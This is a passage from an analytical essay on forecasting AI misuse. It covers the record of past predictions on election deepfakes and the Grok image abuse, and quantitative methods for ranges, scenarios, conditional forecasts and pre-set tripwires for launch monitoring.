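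The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the fake Biden call. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its services and blocked images of real people. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that the attention mattered. If so, it would be unfair to count a quiet election against the forecasters, though anyone whose warning fails could make the same defence.

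A forecaster can deal with this problem in advance by giving two conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of a flood of misuse if nobody adds safeguards and a 15% chance if governments and companies do. Only one can be scored, because only one condition comes true, but the forecaster has said how much the safeguards should matter and can't invent the explanation afterwards.

### The 2026 midterms

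Forecasts for the next US election were more specific. In December 2025, WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* reported that people expected campaigns to use realistic AI images of their opponents much more often. In February, Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* predicted more of these attacks and deepfakes meant to frighten people out of voting.

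The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its counts for 2026 rose quickly.

| Date of count | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote on 3 November | Close to 300 | More than $187 million |

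The final total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Nieman Lab, 2026). Closer attention may explain part of the increase, because the group began this line of analysis only in May 2026, but no plausible change in detection would explain a factor of 3,000. The group found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, and Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the result as an undercount.

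The $187 million is the estimated cost of running all ads made even partly with AI, whether or not they were deceptive. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that, for a given ad, the AI may have supplied only a stock image of a handshake. Other ads were obvious jokes, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, plotting inside a Trojan horse with other politicians in Greek armour. But an ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a realistic copy of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue that Talarico never gave.

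An earlier Republican ad about Talarico is harder to classify because it combined genuine posts with a fabricated performance. A computer-generated Talarico read out posts that the real one had written years before, then added "So true", with a small "AI generated" label in the corner, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

Legality isn't a reliable test of whether an ad is deceptive, because no general federal law requires political ads to disclose their use of AI and only about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaigns. Disclaimers don't help much with counting deceptive ads either. More than 70% of the ads had none, but some of those may have used AI only for scenery, and one ad with a disclaimer showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Spending is also a poor guide to how much deception there was. The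 group behind the El-Sayed ad had spent about $92,000 opposing him, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $137 million counted by then.

The ads seem to have had little effect on the result. In March, strategists and experts told Reuters that deepfake ads appeared effective. By November, strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads hadn't swayed voters. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and both El-Sayed and Talarico won. But these results are weak evidence, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

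The expected surge in foreign activity around election day also did not happen, and the vote passed without major disruption, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. This is evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would frighten voters away, although researchers can see very little of what people send each other in private messaging apps.

The midterms also offer a rough test of the idea that safeguards prevented a flood of AI material in 2024. By 2026 the US government had cut back its election protection teams, and Meta and X had dropped professional fact-checking. The amount of AI material rose enormously, as expected, but voters still seemed unmoved. Video tools had also become better and cheaper, so the weaker safeguards can't explain the whole increase.

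Some of the harm may not show up in votes. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, worries less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fake. A count of AI-made ads can't measure such dismissals.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X gained a feature for altering photographs of real people with the site's chatbot, Grok. They could use it to remove a person's clothes, add a bikini or change the pose. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav.

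The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted publicly in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It judged 12,995 of the sample (65%) to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

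These totals differ mainly because the centre's 3 million includes men and children. Its figure for women alone was just under 2 million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million, because the sample of 20,000 gives the 65% a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. The centre's estimate of around 23,000 images of children is less certain. It is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put it off by about 20% in either direction. Both groups counted only public posts, so they would have missed any images people made in private.

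The centre's total averages about 190 sexualised images a minute. If the newspaper's nine days fall within the centre's eleven, only about 200,000 of the 4.6 million images came from the other two days. Those were probably the first two, which would mean daily output rose about fivefold almost at once. Nearly all of the counted images already existed by the time X limited the feature to paying users.

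Sexual deepfakes of real women were well known long before this, so predicting this type of misuse took no special foresight. OpenAI's 2019 warning about easy public interfaces fits the mechanism well, though it was about text and didn't say when the misuse would happen. The scale would have been much harder to foresee from ordinary chatbot traffic, which doesn't show the effect of a feature that makes the abuse easy. OpenAI's graders had flagged about 0.09% of GPT-5.2's replies for disallowed sexual content, compared with 65% of the images that Grok posted. The definitions differ, and OpenAI's figure covers mostly text, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 700-fold.

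### Type, timing and scale

| Prediction | Type | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text (2019) | Right, but for later models | Too early, if it meant GPT-2 itself | No amount given |
| Language models will change influence operations (2023) | Right about cheaper versions of old tactics, unproven on the rest | No date given | No amount given |
| Deepfakes will flood the 2024 election | Partly right, since most were memes | Too early | Much too high |
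| Campaigns will use many more attack deepfakes in 2026 | Right | Right | Right direction, no amount given |
| Deepfakes will frighten voters away in 2026 | No sign of it on a large scale | Wrong so far | Too high |
| An easy interface will set off misuse (2019, applied to Grok) | Too general to score | Left open | No amount given |

These cases only partly support the view that forecasters get the type of misuse right but its timing and scale wrong. In several of them, the forecasters made no prediction about timing or scale, so they couldn't have misjudged either. Their success on type is also less impressive than it looks, since a long list of possible misuses will usually include the one that happens. Two of the election forecasts are counterexamples to the view. The prediction of more attack deepfakes in 2026 got both the year and the type right, and the fear of voter intimidation seems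 to have been wrong about the type.

The one clearly successful prediction was nearly impossible to get wrong. Ben Colman, whose company sells deepfake detection, said in February 2026 that there would "undoubtedly be an increase" in attack deepfakes, and even a 1% increase would have proved him right. A riskier forecast might have given a 90% chance that the Wesleyan Media Project would find between $1 million and $50 million of spending on AI-made ads by election day. That range would have sounded bold because the previous cycle had less than $50,000 of such spending, but its upper limit would still have been too low by a factor of almost four.

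Since the errors ran in both directions, forecasters can't correct for them by always raising or lowering their estimates. A better starting point is Goldstein and colleagues' argument that a propagandist needs four things: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience that it affects. GPT-2 was barely capable enough. The influence operations had good models but mostly struggled to reach people, and the midterm campaigns paid to reach people but apparently didn't persuade them. Grok combined the model, the access and the audience in one product, and the abuse didn't depend on persuading anyone, because a sexualised image can humiliate a woman even when everyone knows it is fake. Before a launch, a developer could check which of these requirements a new feature meets, and expect fast growth in any kind of misuse that has no unmet requirements left.

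## How should uncertainty be expressed in ranges and scenarios?

A ranged forecast gives an interval with a stated probability, or a full distribution, instead of one number. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance that a new model will attract between 5 and 20 million users in its first month. The remaining 10% is usually split evenly, with a 5% chance of fewer than 5 million and a 5% chance of more than 20 million. The limits are then called the 5% and 95% quantiles, because the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below the lower limit and a 95% chance of falling below the upper one.

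### Scoring a range

A useful range is both calibrated and sharp. A forecaster's 90% ranges are calibrated if about nine in ten of them contain the outcome, and sharp if they are narrow. A standard score for 90% ranges rewards both:

**score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses it**

Lower scores are better. The score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the two limits. Zhou and colleagues also used pinball loss for their adoption curves.

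Suppose one forecaster predicts 5 to 20 million users and another predicts 8 to 12 million. If the model gets 10 million, they score 15 and 4, the widths of their ranges, and the second is better because lower scores are better. If it gets 15 million, the first still scores 15, but the second scores 4 + 20 × 3 = 64 because its range missed by 3 million. If every miss is by 3 million, the narrower range has the better average score as long as it misses less than about 18% of the time.

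Checking calibration takes many forecasts. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only 75% of the time still has a 41% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, which would look acceptable. Developers launch only a few major models a year, so to collect enough forecasts they would need to predict several quantities for each launch, and the errors in those forecasts may not be independent.

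### Combining uncertain factors

Suppose the 90% ranges for the three factors in the basic misuse calculation are 3.2 million to 32 million users in a model's first month, 0.01% to 0.1% of them attempting misuse, and 1% to 10% of attempts succeeding. Multiplying the three low ends gives about 3 successful misuses, and the three high ends give about 3,200. This thousandfold range is much wider than a 90% range should be, because all three factors would rarely be at the same extreme at once.

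A better calculation needs an assumption about the shape of each distribution. A log-normal distribution is a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples: the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the outcome is as likely to be double the median as half of it. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, follows from the width of the range. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so for a tenfold range

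**σ = ln 10 / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.70**

Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. If the factors are independent, their variances add too:

**combined σ = √(0.70² + 0.70² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.21**

The median is about 100 successful misuses, and the 90% range is about 14 to 735, calculated as 100 × e^(±1.645 × 1.21). The top of this range is 54 times the bottom. Under the same assumptions, the chance of exceeding 3,200 is about 0.2%.

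The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. A heavily publicized launch brings in more users, but it may also attract more people who mean harm and help them share jailbreaks. If each pair of the three factors has a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the 90% range widens to about 6 to 1,680. With perfect correlation, all three reach their extremes together, and the thousandfold range is correct. Correlation can also be negative, since a free app may gain millions of users who only want harmless help, such as recipes, which lowers the share attempting misuse. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of users and that share, with the success rate independent of both, narrows the range to about 20 to 510.

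Better knowledge of a single factor can still leave a wide overall range. If the developer could predict uptake within a twofold range instead of a tenfold one, and the factors were independent, the range for successful misuses would still run from about 19 to 530. For distributions that aren't log-normal, a forecaster can use random draws, as Righetti did for bioterrorism, but the draws must reproduce any correlations, or the resulting range will be as overconfident as the formula's.

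### One number and lopsided costs

In the independent case, the median is 100 successful misuses, but the mean is about 209 because rare months have very high counts. Either number could be reported as "the forecast", but planners may need a different one.

Suppose that keeping enough staff to investigate one case costs $1,000 a month, and that each uninvestigated case does $5,000 of damage. Capacity for one more case is worth paying for if the chance of needing it is above one in five, so the company should plan for the 80% quantile, about 280 cases. Staffing for the median would leave it short of investigators half the time. If unused staff were the more expensive mistake, the right plan would be below the median. A forecaster who supplies only one number makes this choice for the planner, probably without knowing the costs.

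### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys and a panel of 339 experts. Panellists typically give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for uncertain quantities.

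In one question, experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central estimate was 18%. Experts typically gave a 50% chance that the share would fall between 9% and 28%, a range that reflects their own uncertainty. Disagreement among experts is measured by the spread of their central estimates, a quarter of which were 9% or lower and a quarter 30% or higher. If every expert had said 18% but been very unsure about it, the central estimates would have had no spread, giving a false impression of certainty.

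Murphy and colleagues therefore combined the experts' individual distributions into one. The middle half of this pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The experts' individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of its variance, and disagreement among them accounts for 47%. They caution that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate method, since the result can be miscalibrated even if every individual forecast is calibrated.

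The 2030 forecast is still open, but some earlier figures are available. According to the page for Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on the same question, the median expert expected 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. Todd reported an actual share of 5.7% at the end of 2025, so the first forecast was too low. However, the survey had told experts that the share in late 2024 was 2%, and the researchers behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts had therefore overestimated growth, since they expected the share to double from 2% and it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

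By the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. It was 4.1% roughly seven quarters earlier. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each quarter, it will reach about 8% by the end of 2027 and 12% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 9% and 19% by those dates. Both paths are consistent with the panel's forecasts so far.

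The panel has done worse on AI capabilities. The median expert expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but models had passed that score by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

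These misses are weaker evidence of bad calibration than they seem. Faster progress than expected raises every capability score together, so a dozen misses may all reflect one error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts take this view and expect forecasters to do better later. Others think the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk*, which covers 38 questions from an earlier tournament, also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Until someone settles the matter, it would be prudent to raise the upper limits of ranges that depend on capability, and to forecast separately for faster and slower progress.

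### Building scenarios

A scenario is a consistent description of one way events could go. Scenarios are useful when a few large uncertainties affect many quantities at once, because a separate range for each quantity doesn't show which values would occur together.

The first step is to choose the drivers, the uncertain conditions that most affect the decision. A forecaster can find them by varying one condition at a time and checking whether the best plan changes. Drivers should be outside the developer's control, such as a rival's launch or the spread of a jailbreak. The developer sets the price and the release date, so those belong in the plan.

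The next step is to combine the drivers into scenarios and discard any that couldn't happen. A scenario that limits access to 10,000 approved users can't also have 30 million people using the model. Each remaining scenario should include the consequences of its assumptions, so a surge in users should also bring more abuse reports and slower servers. Detail helps planners see these connections, but it can make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely.

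Suppose 0.03% of users attempt misuse, and the four scenarios differ in uptake and in whether a jailbreak spreads, raising the success rate from 1% to 10%. The table compares three sizes of abuse team across these scenarios, using the earlier costs of $1,000 for each case the team has capacity to investigate and $5,000 for each case it doesn't.

| Scenario | Successful misuses in a month | Cost with a team for 90 cases | Cost with a team for 300 | Cost with a team for 900 |
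|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, no jailbreak spreads | 30 | $90,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 30 million users, no jailbreak spreads | 90 | $90,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 10 million users, a jailbreak spreads | 300 | $1.14 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 30 million users, a jailbreak spreads | 900 | $4.14 million | $3.3 million | $900,000 |

The team sized for 300 cases can handle three of the four scenarios, but not a popular launch that coincides with a jailbreak. The company needs to know how likely that combination is before it pays for a team three times as large. If a launch has a 20% chance of being popular and a 30% chance of a jailbreak, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 6%. If half of all popular launches are jailbroken, the chance of both is 10%.

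Assigning probabilities to scenarios makes sense when the scenarios cover every possibility without overlap and planners must weigh a loss in one against a gain in another. Probabilities are unnecessary when the purpose is only to find out what would make a plan fail. A scenario describing one particular attack on a company's servers is a good stress test, but the probability of that exact attack would be tiny and of little use.

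### Cybercrime under slow and rapid progress

In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast losses from cyber-enabled crime in two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts of losses reported to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

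| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for losses in 2031 was $70 billion, but they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A bank that planned only for the median would ignore that possibility.

The rapid forecast isn't obviously pessimistic. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and had more than doubled by 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is above the median even for rapid progress. The panel may expect growth to slow, or it may be underestimating again. The figures cover all reported cyber-enabled crime, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and they exclude unreported losses. Estimates of the total are also unreliable.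 GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a review of 27 estimates, notes concerns that security vendors' commercial interests may have inflated many of the best-known ones.

To get one overall forecast, a planner has to weight the scenarios by their probabilities. Suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance, and losses of $93 billion or more have a 25% chance with rapid progress and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of such losses is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5%, or 10%. Averages can be combined in the same way, but medians can't, so a weighted average of the scenario medians, $46 billion and $70 billion, would not be the overall median.

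A team led by Ezra Karger also used this two-stage design to forecast economic growth, asking economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for the probabilities of three AI scenarios, then for growth in each. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement on Investing) reports that the growth forecasts included 10% and 90% quantiles, so readers can separate uncertainty about AI from uncertainty about its effects.

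### The wording dispute

The panel's first survey also used scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the way the institute reported the answers led to a dispute. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why it mattered.

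Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the expert's best answer under squared-error scoring, which this survey used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%, which also differs from the expert's real probability of 23%.

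Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others gave a share of the panel, so the average of 23% has no clear meaning. Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. People who expected less progress than that had to choose it as the closest match.

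The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel because votes can be counted, whereas nobody can objectively score whether progress was "rapid". It also pointed out that its main findings didn't depend on this question, which was one of 18. Both points are fair, but an easily scored question is of little use if it doesn't reveal what people believe. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question for scoring. In spring 2026 the institute still asked about the panel, but it clearly asked for a probability, namely that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

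### Forecasts conditional on launch choices

Developers can also ask how the outcome would change if they launched differently. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how different release dates, publicity strategies and ways of selling the model would affect racing between AI developers. OpenAI feared that such racing would lower safety standards and speed up development. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly than GPT-3's would each reduce this acceleration.

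OpenAI called the method experimental and said recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a new capability is easy to use. The report gives no probabilities or effect sizes, so nobody can score the forecasts, and it doesn't explain how much they influenced the release date. Still, the same design would suit forecasts of uptake and misuse. A developer could ask how many accounts it will ban for cybercrime within six months if it opens the model to everyone in March, and how many if it starts with 10,000 approved users.

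Conditional forecasts can mislead because they don't necessarily measure cause and effect. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a party might be more likely to win an election because the economy is already bad. A forecast of a bad economy if that party wins would then be correct even if the party did nothing to cause it. Forecasts conditional on a model's launch date have the same problem, since developers tend to delay the models that worry them.

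Suppose that half of new models are dangerous, and that delaying a release halves the chance of a serious misuse incident, from 40% to 20% for dangerous models and from 4% to 2% for the rest. If developers delay 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the others, incidents will follow 16.4% of delayed launches and 11.2% of launches on time. A forecaster who knew only whether a launch was late would correctly predict more incidents after a delay, even though delay reduces the risk for every model. To find out how delay affects risk, the developer should describe the model in the question and ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the release date.

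The panel's cybercrime forecasts are similarly ambiguous. The medians for 2026 already differ by $6 billion between scenarios, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Experts may have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI is already advancing faster, or that the world differs in other ways. The $24 billion gap for 2031 therefore does not isolate the damage that better AI would cause.

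AI systems could make conditional forecasts much easier to produce, since they can answer hundreds of variations of a question. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is now testing whether AI can distinguish correlation from causation in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

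Some launch conditions are outside the developer's control. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models were already public. A forecast conditional on "a government restriction" would need to specify whether it includes restrictions on models already released.

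### Numbers under deep uncertainty

All of these methods assume someone can supply reasonable probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the processes that produce the outcome. Misuse of a model with new capabilities may well involve deep uncertainty.

People's probability estimates can change greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Results also depend heavily on definitions. In a study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The Longitudinal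 Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.3%, but it defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, while losses of more than $100 billion were enough in the other study.

Replacing human forecasters with AI models doesn't remove the disagreement. In September 2026, four leading models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's headline figure of 6% is the median of these estimates and doesn't show their fivefold spread.

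Robust decision-making reduces the reliance on such numbers. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a plan in many possible futures, often thousands, to find the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan and compare the alternatives. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well across many futures to one that is best only if a particular forecast is right.

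One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a scenario and what the best available plan would have cost. In the table of abuse teams, the greatest regret is $3.24 million for the smallest team, $2.4 million for the middle one and $810,000 for the largest. A company that wanted to minimise its greatest regret would choose the largest team, without having to estimate how likely each scenario is.

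The drawback is that someone still has to decide which scenarios to include, and without probabilities an outlandish scenario has as much influence as a likely one. If a manager adds a case with 5,000 misuses and the option of a team large enough to handle them, the same rule will select that team, at $5 million a month, however unlikely the case is. Probabilities also let a company score its forecasts and learn from them, which it can't do with a list of possible scenarios.

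The two approaches work well together if analysts ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. The largest abuse team costs $600,000 a month more than the middle one and saves $3 million in the worst scenario, so it is worth having only if that scenario is more than 20% likely. Colleagues who put the chance at 6% and 10% can still agree on the middle team. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 40%, they would not agree, and a better option might be the middle team plus outside investigators whom the company pays only if cases exceed a set number.

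## Which warning signs and responses should be fixed in advance?

A company has a simple contingency plan if it decides before launch to hire outside investigators only when misuse cases exceed a set number. The plan specifies the response, the condition that triggers it, called a tripwire, and the person who carries it out. Deciding these early means staff don't have to argue about what a number means once it starts to look bad.

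### The parts of a tripwire

A usable tripwire specifies an indicator, a threshold, a time window, a response and the person who decides. For example, if confirmed fraud reports exceed 3.5 per million users in a calendar week, the head of the abuse team halves the message limit for new accounts within 24 hours. Without the time window, staff wouldn't know whether to count reports over a week or a year. Each manager could also wait for another to act if nobody were named. The plan should also state what ends the response, or a temporary limit may become permanent because nobody has the job of lifting it.

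For the most severe kinds of misuse, the threshold can be a single confirmed case. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early, detailed proposal for responding to dangers found after release, gives the example of evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to an older model until it had fixed the problem.

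Capability tripwires concern what a model can do, and a company checks them before release. It can check usage tripwires only after release, because they concern what people do with the model. A model can pass every capability check and still set off a usage tripwire, for example, if a new feature makes an old kind of abuse easier.

### Signposts and triggers

The idea of fixing warning signs and responses in advance comes from planning under uncertainty. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and choose signposts, signs that an assumption is failing. In a 2001 paper on adaptive policies, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added triggers, the signpost values at which planners carry out an action they have already prepared.

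The plan for an AI launch might assume that no more than 20 million people will use the model in the first month. The number of users is the signpost, and reaching 15 million by the end of the second week might be the trigger for adding abuse reviewers. Adaptive plans can also include triggers for taking advantage of good news. For example, a developer that begins with 10,000 approved users could decide in advance how low misuse must stay, and for how long, before it admits 100,000.

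A trigger must fire early enough for the response to work. If misuse doubles every two weeks and identity checks take four weeks to introduce, misuse will quadruple in the meantime. The company therefore has to set the threshold at a quarter of the level it is willing to tolerate.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies similar reasoning to model capabilities. A tripwire capability is one that could lead to catastrophe and so requires strong, possibly costly protections. It is the "if" in an if-then commitment. If a model has the capability, the developer must have the protections in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates the idea with a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

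Karnofsky proposes five criteria for choosing these capabilities. Each capability should have a plausible way to cause harm, protections against it should be hard to put in place, and the potential damage should be very high. For damage, Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion. The capability should also be described precisely enough to guide test design, and it should be one that could emerge fairly soon. The six candidates include advising a non-expert on weapons of mass destruction, greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software vulnerabilities, and making professional persuasion far more cost-effective.

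Fraud, for example, might not meet the damage criterion, because early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew very large. Much everyday misuse probably doesn't meet it either. Capability tripwires of this kind therefore leave most of the misuse an abuse team handles to usage tripwires.

### Thresholds for capability

A company could set a limit on risk, such as one expected harmful event a year, and use it to work out a limit on capability, which evaluators can measure more reliably. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommend this as the main use of a risk limit. They advise against deciding releases by comparing a risk forecast directly with the limit, because estimates of risk are still unreliable.

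Suppose a company will accept one harmful event a year, expects 1,000 people to attempt a certain kind of misuse, and thinks one success in a hundred leads to a harmful event. It can then tolerate 100 successes, so it should release the model only if it estimates from tests that fewer than 10% of attempts would succeed. If it expects 10,000 people to try, the limit falls to 1%. The capability threshold therefore depends on the uptake forecast, and a tenfold error in the forecast number of attempts makes the threshold wrong by a factor of ten.

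Easy tests can give reassurance only while models fail them. A model that can't answer questions about weapons is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making one, but a model that can answer them may still be far from able to give that guidance. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. If a model passes, no other practical test could show that it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the model may well have it.

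These tests are expensive, so companies start with cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence in which developers first compare the new model with one they already consider safe, then test for the skills experts consider the main obstacles to harm, and simulate large parts of an attack if no obstacle seems to remain. Schuett and colleagues add that developers should assess how close a model is to each threshold. A model just below a threshold may cross it after release, when users give it better tools.

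### False alarms and missed warnings

Usage tripwires have to separate real changes from chance. Suppose a company expects 20 abuse reports a week, and the reports are independent of one another. The weekly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports is

**P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!**

where λ is the expected number. Adding up the probabilities from 35 upwards gives 0.15% when λ is 20 and 81% when it is 40. A tripwire that fires at 35 reports therefore gives a false alarm about once in 13 years, and in any given week has about a four-in-five chance of catching a true doubling. The chance of missing a doubling two weeks in a row is about 4%.

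The table shows what happens at other thresholds, and when a company watches thirty independent indicators of this kind.

| Reports needed to fire | False alarm in a given week, one indicator | At least one false alarm in a given week, thirty indicators | Chance of catching a doubling in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2% | 48% | 96% |
| 35 | 0.15% | 4% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 52% |

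With thirty indicators and a threshold of 35, the company should expect two or three false alarms a year, which a team can manage. With a threshold of 30, it should expect one about every other week. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms start to treat every alarm as false. They suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses. Here, an analyst might read the cases at 30 reports, and the company might tighten limits for everyone at 40.

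Real reports often arrive in clusters, because one published jailbreak can produce dozens of similar attempts. If clustering doubles the variance of the weekly count, a threshold of 35 fires by chance in about 2% of weeks instead of 0.15% (assuming a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for clustered counts). With thirty such indicators, at least one would give a false alarm in nearly half of all weeks. A company should therefore set thresholds from the week-to-week variation it has seen, or from a comparable launch if it has no history of its own.

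Growth causes a larger problem. If the number of users triples and the misuse rate stays the same, the company should expect 60 reports a week. A tripwire set at 35 will almost certainly fire, making a successful launch look like a wave of abuse. The threshold should therefore be a rate per user. If the original 20 reports came from 10 million users, a threshold of 35 is 3.5 per million. Chance matters less in larger counts, so at 30 million users the company could lower the threshold to 2.8 per million, or 85 reports. It would still have only about a 0.14% chance of a false alarm in a given week, and it would catch a doubling of the misuse rate more than 99.9% of the time. Staffing needs a separate trigger, based on the total number of reports.

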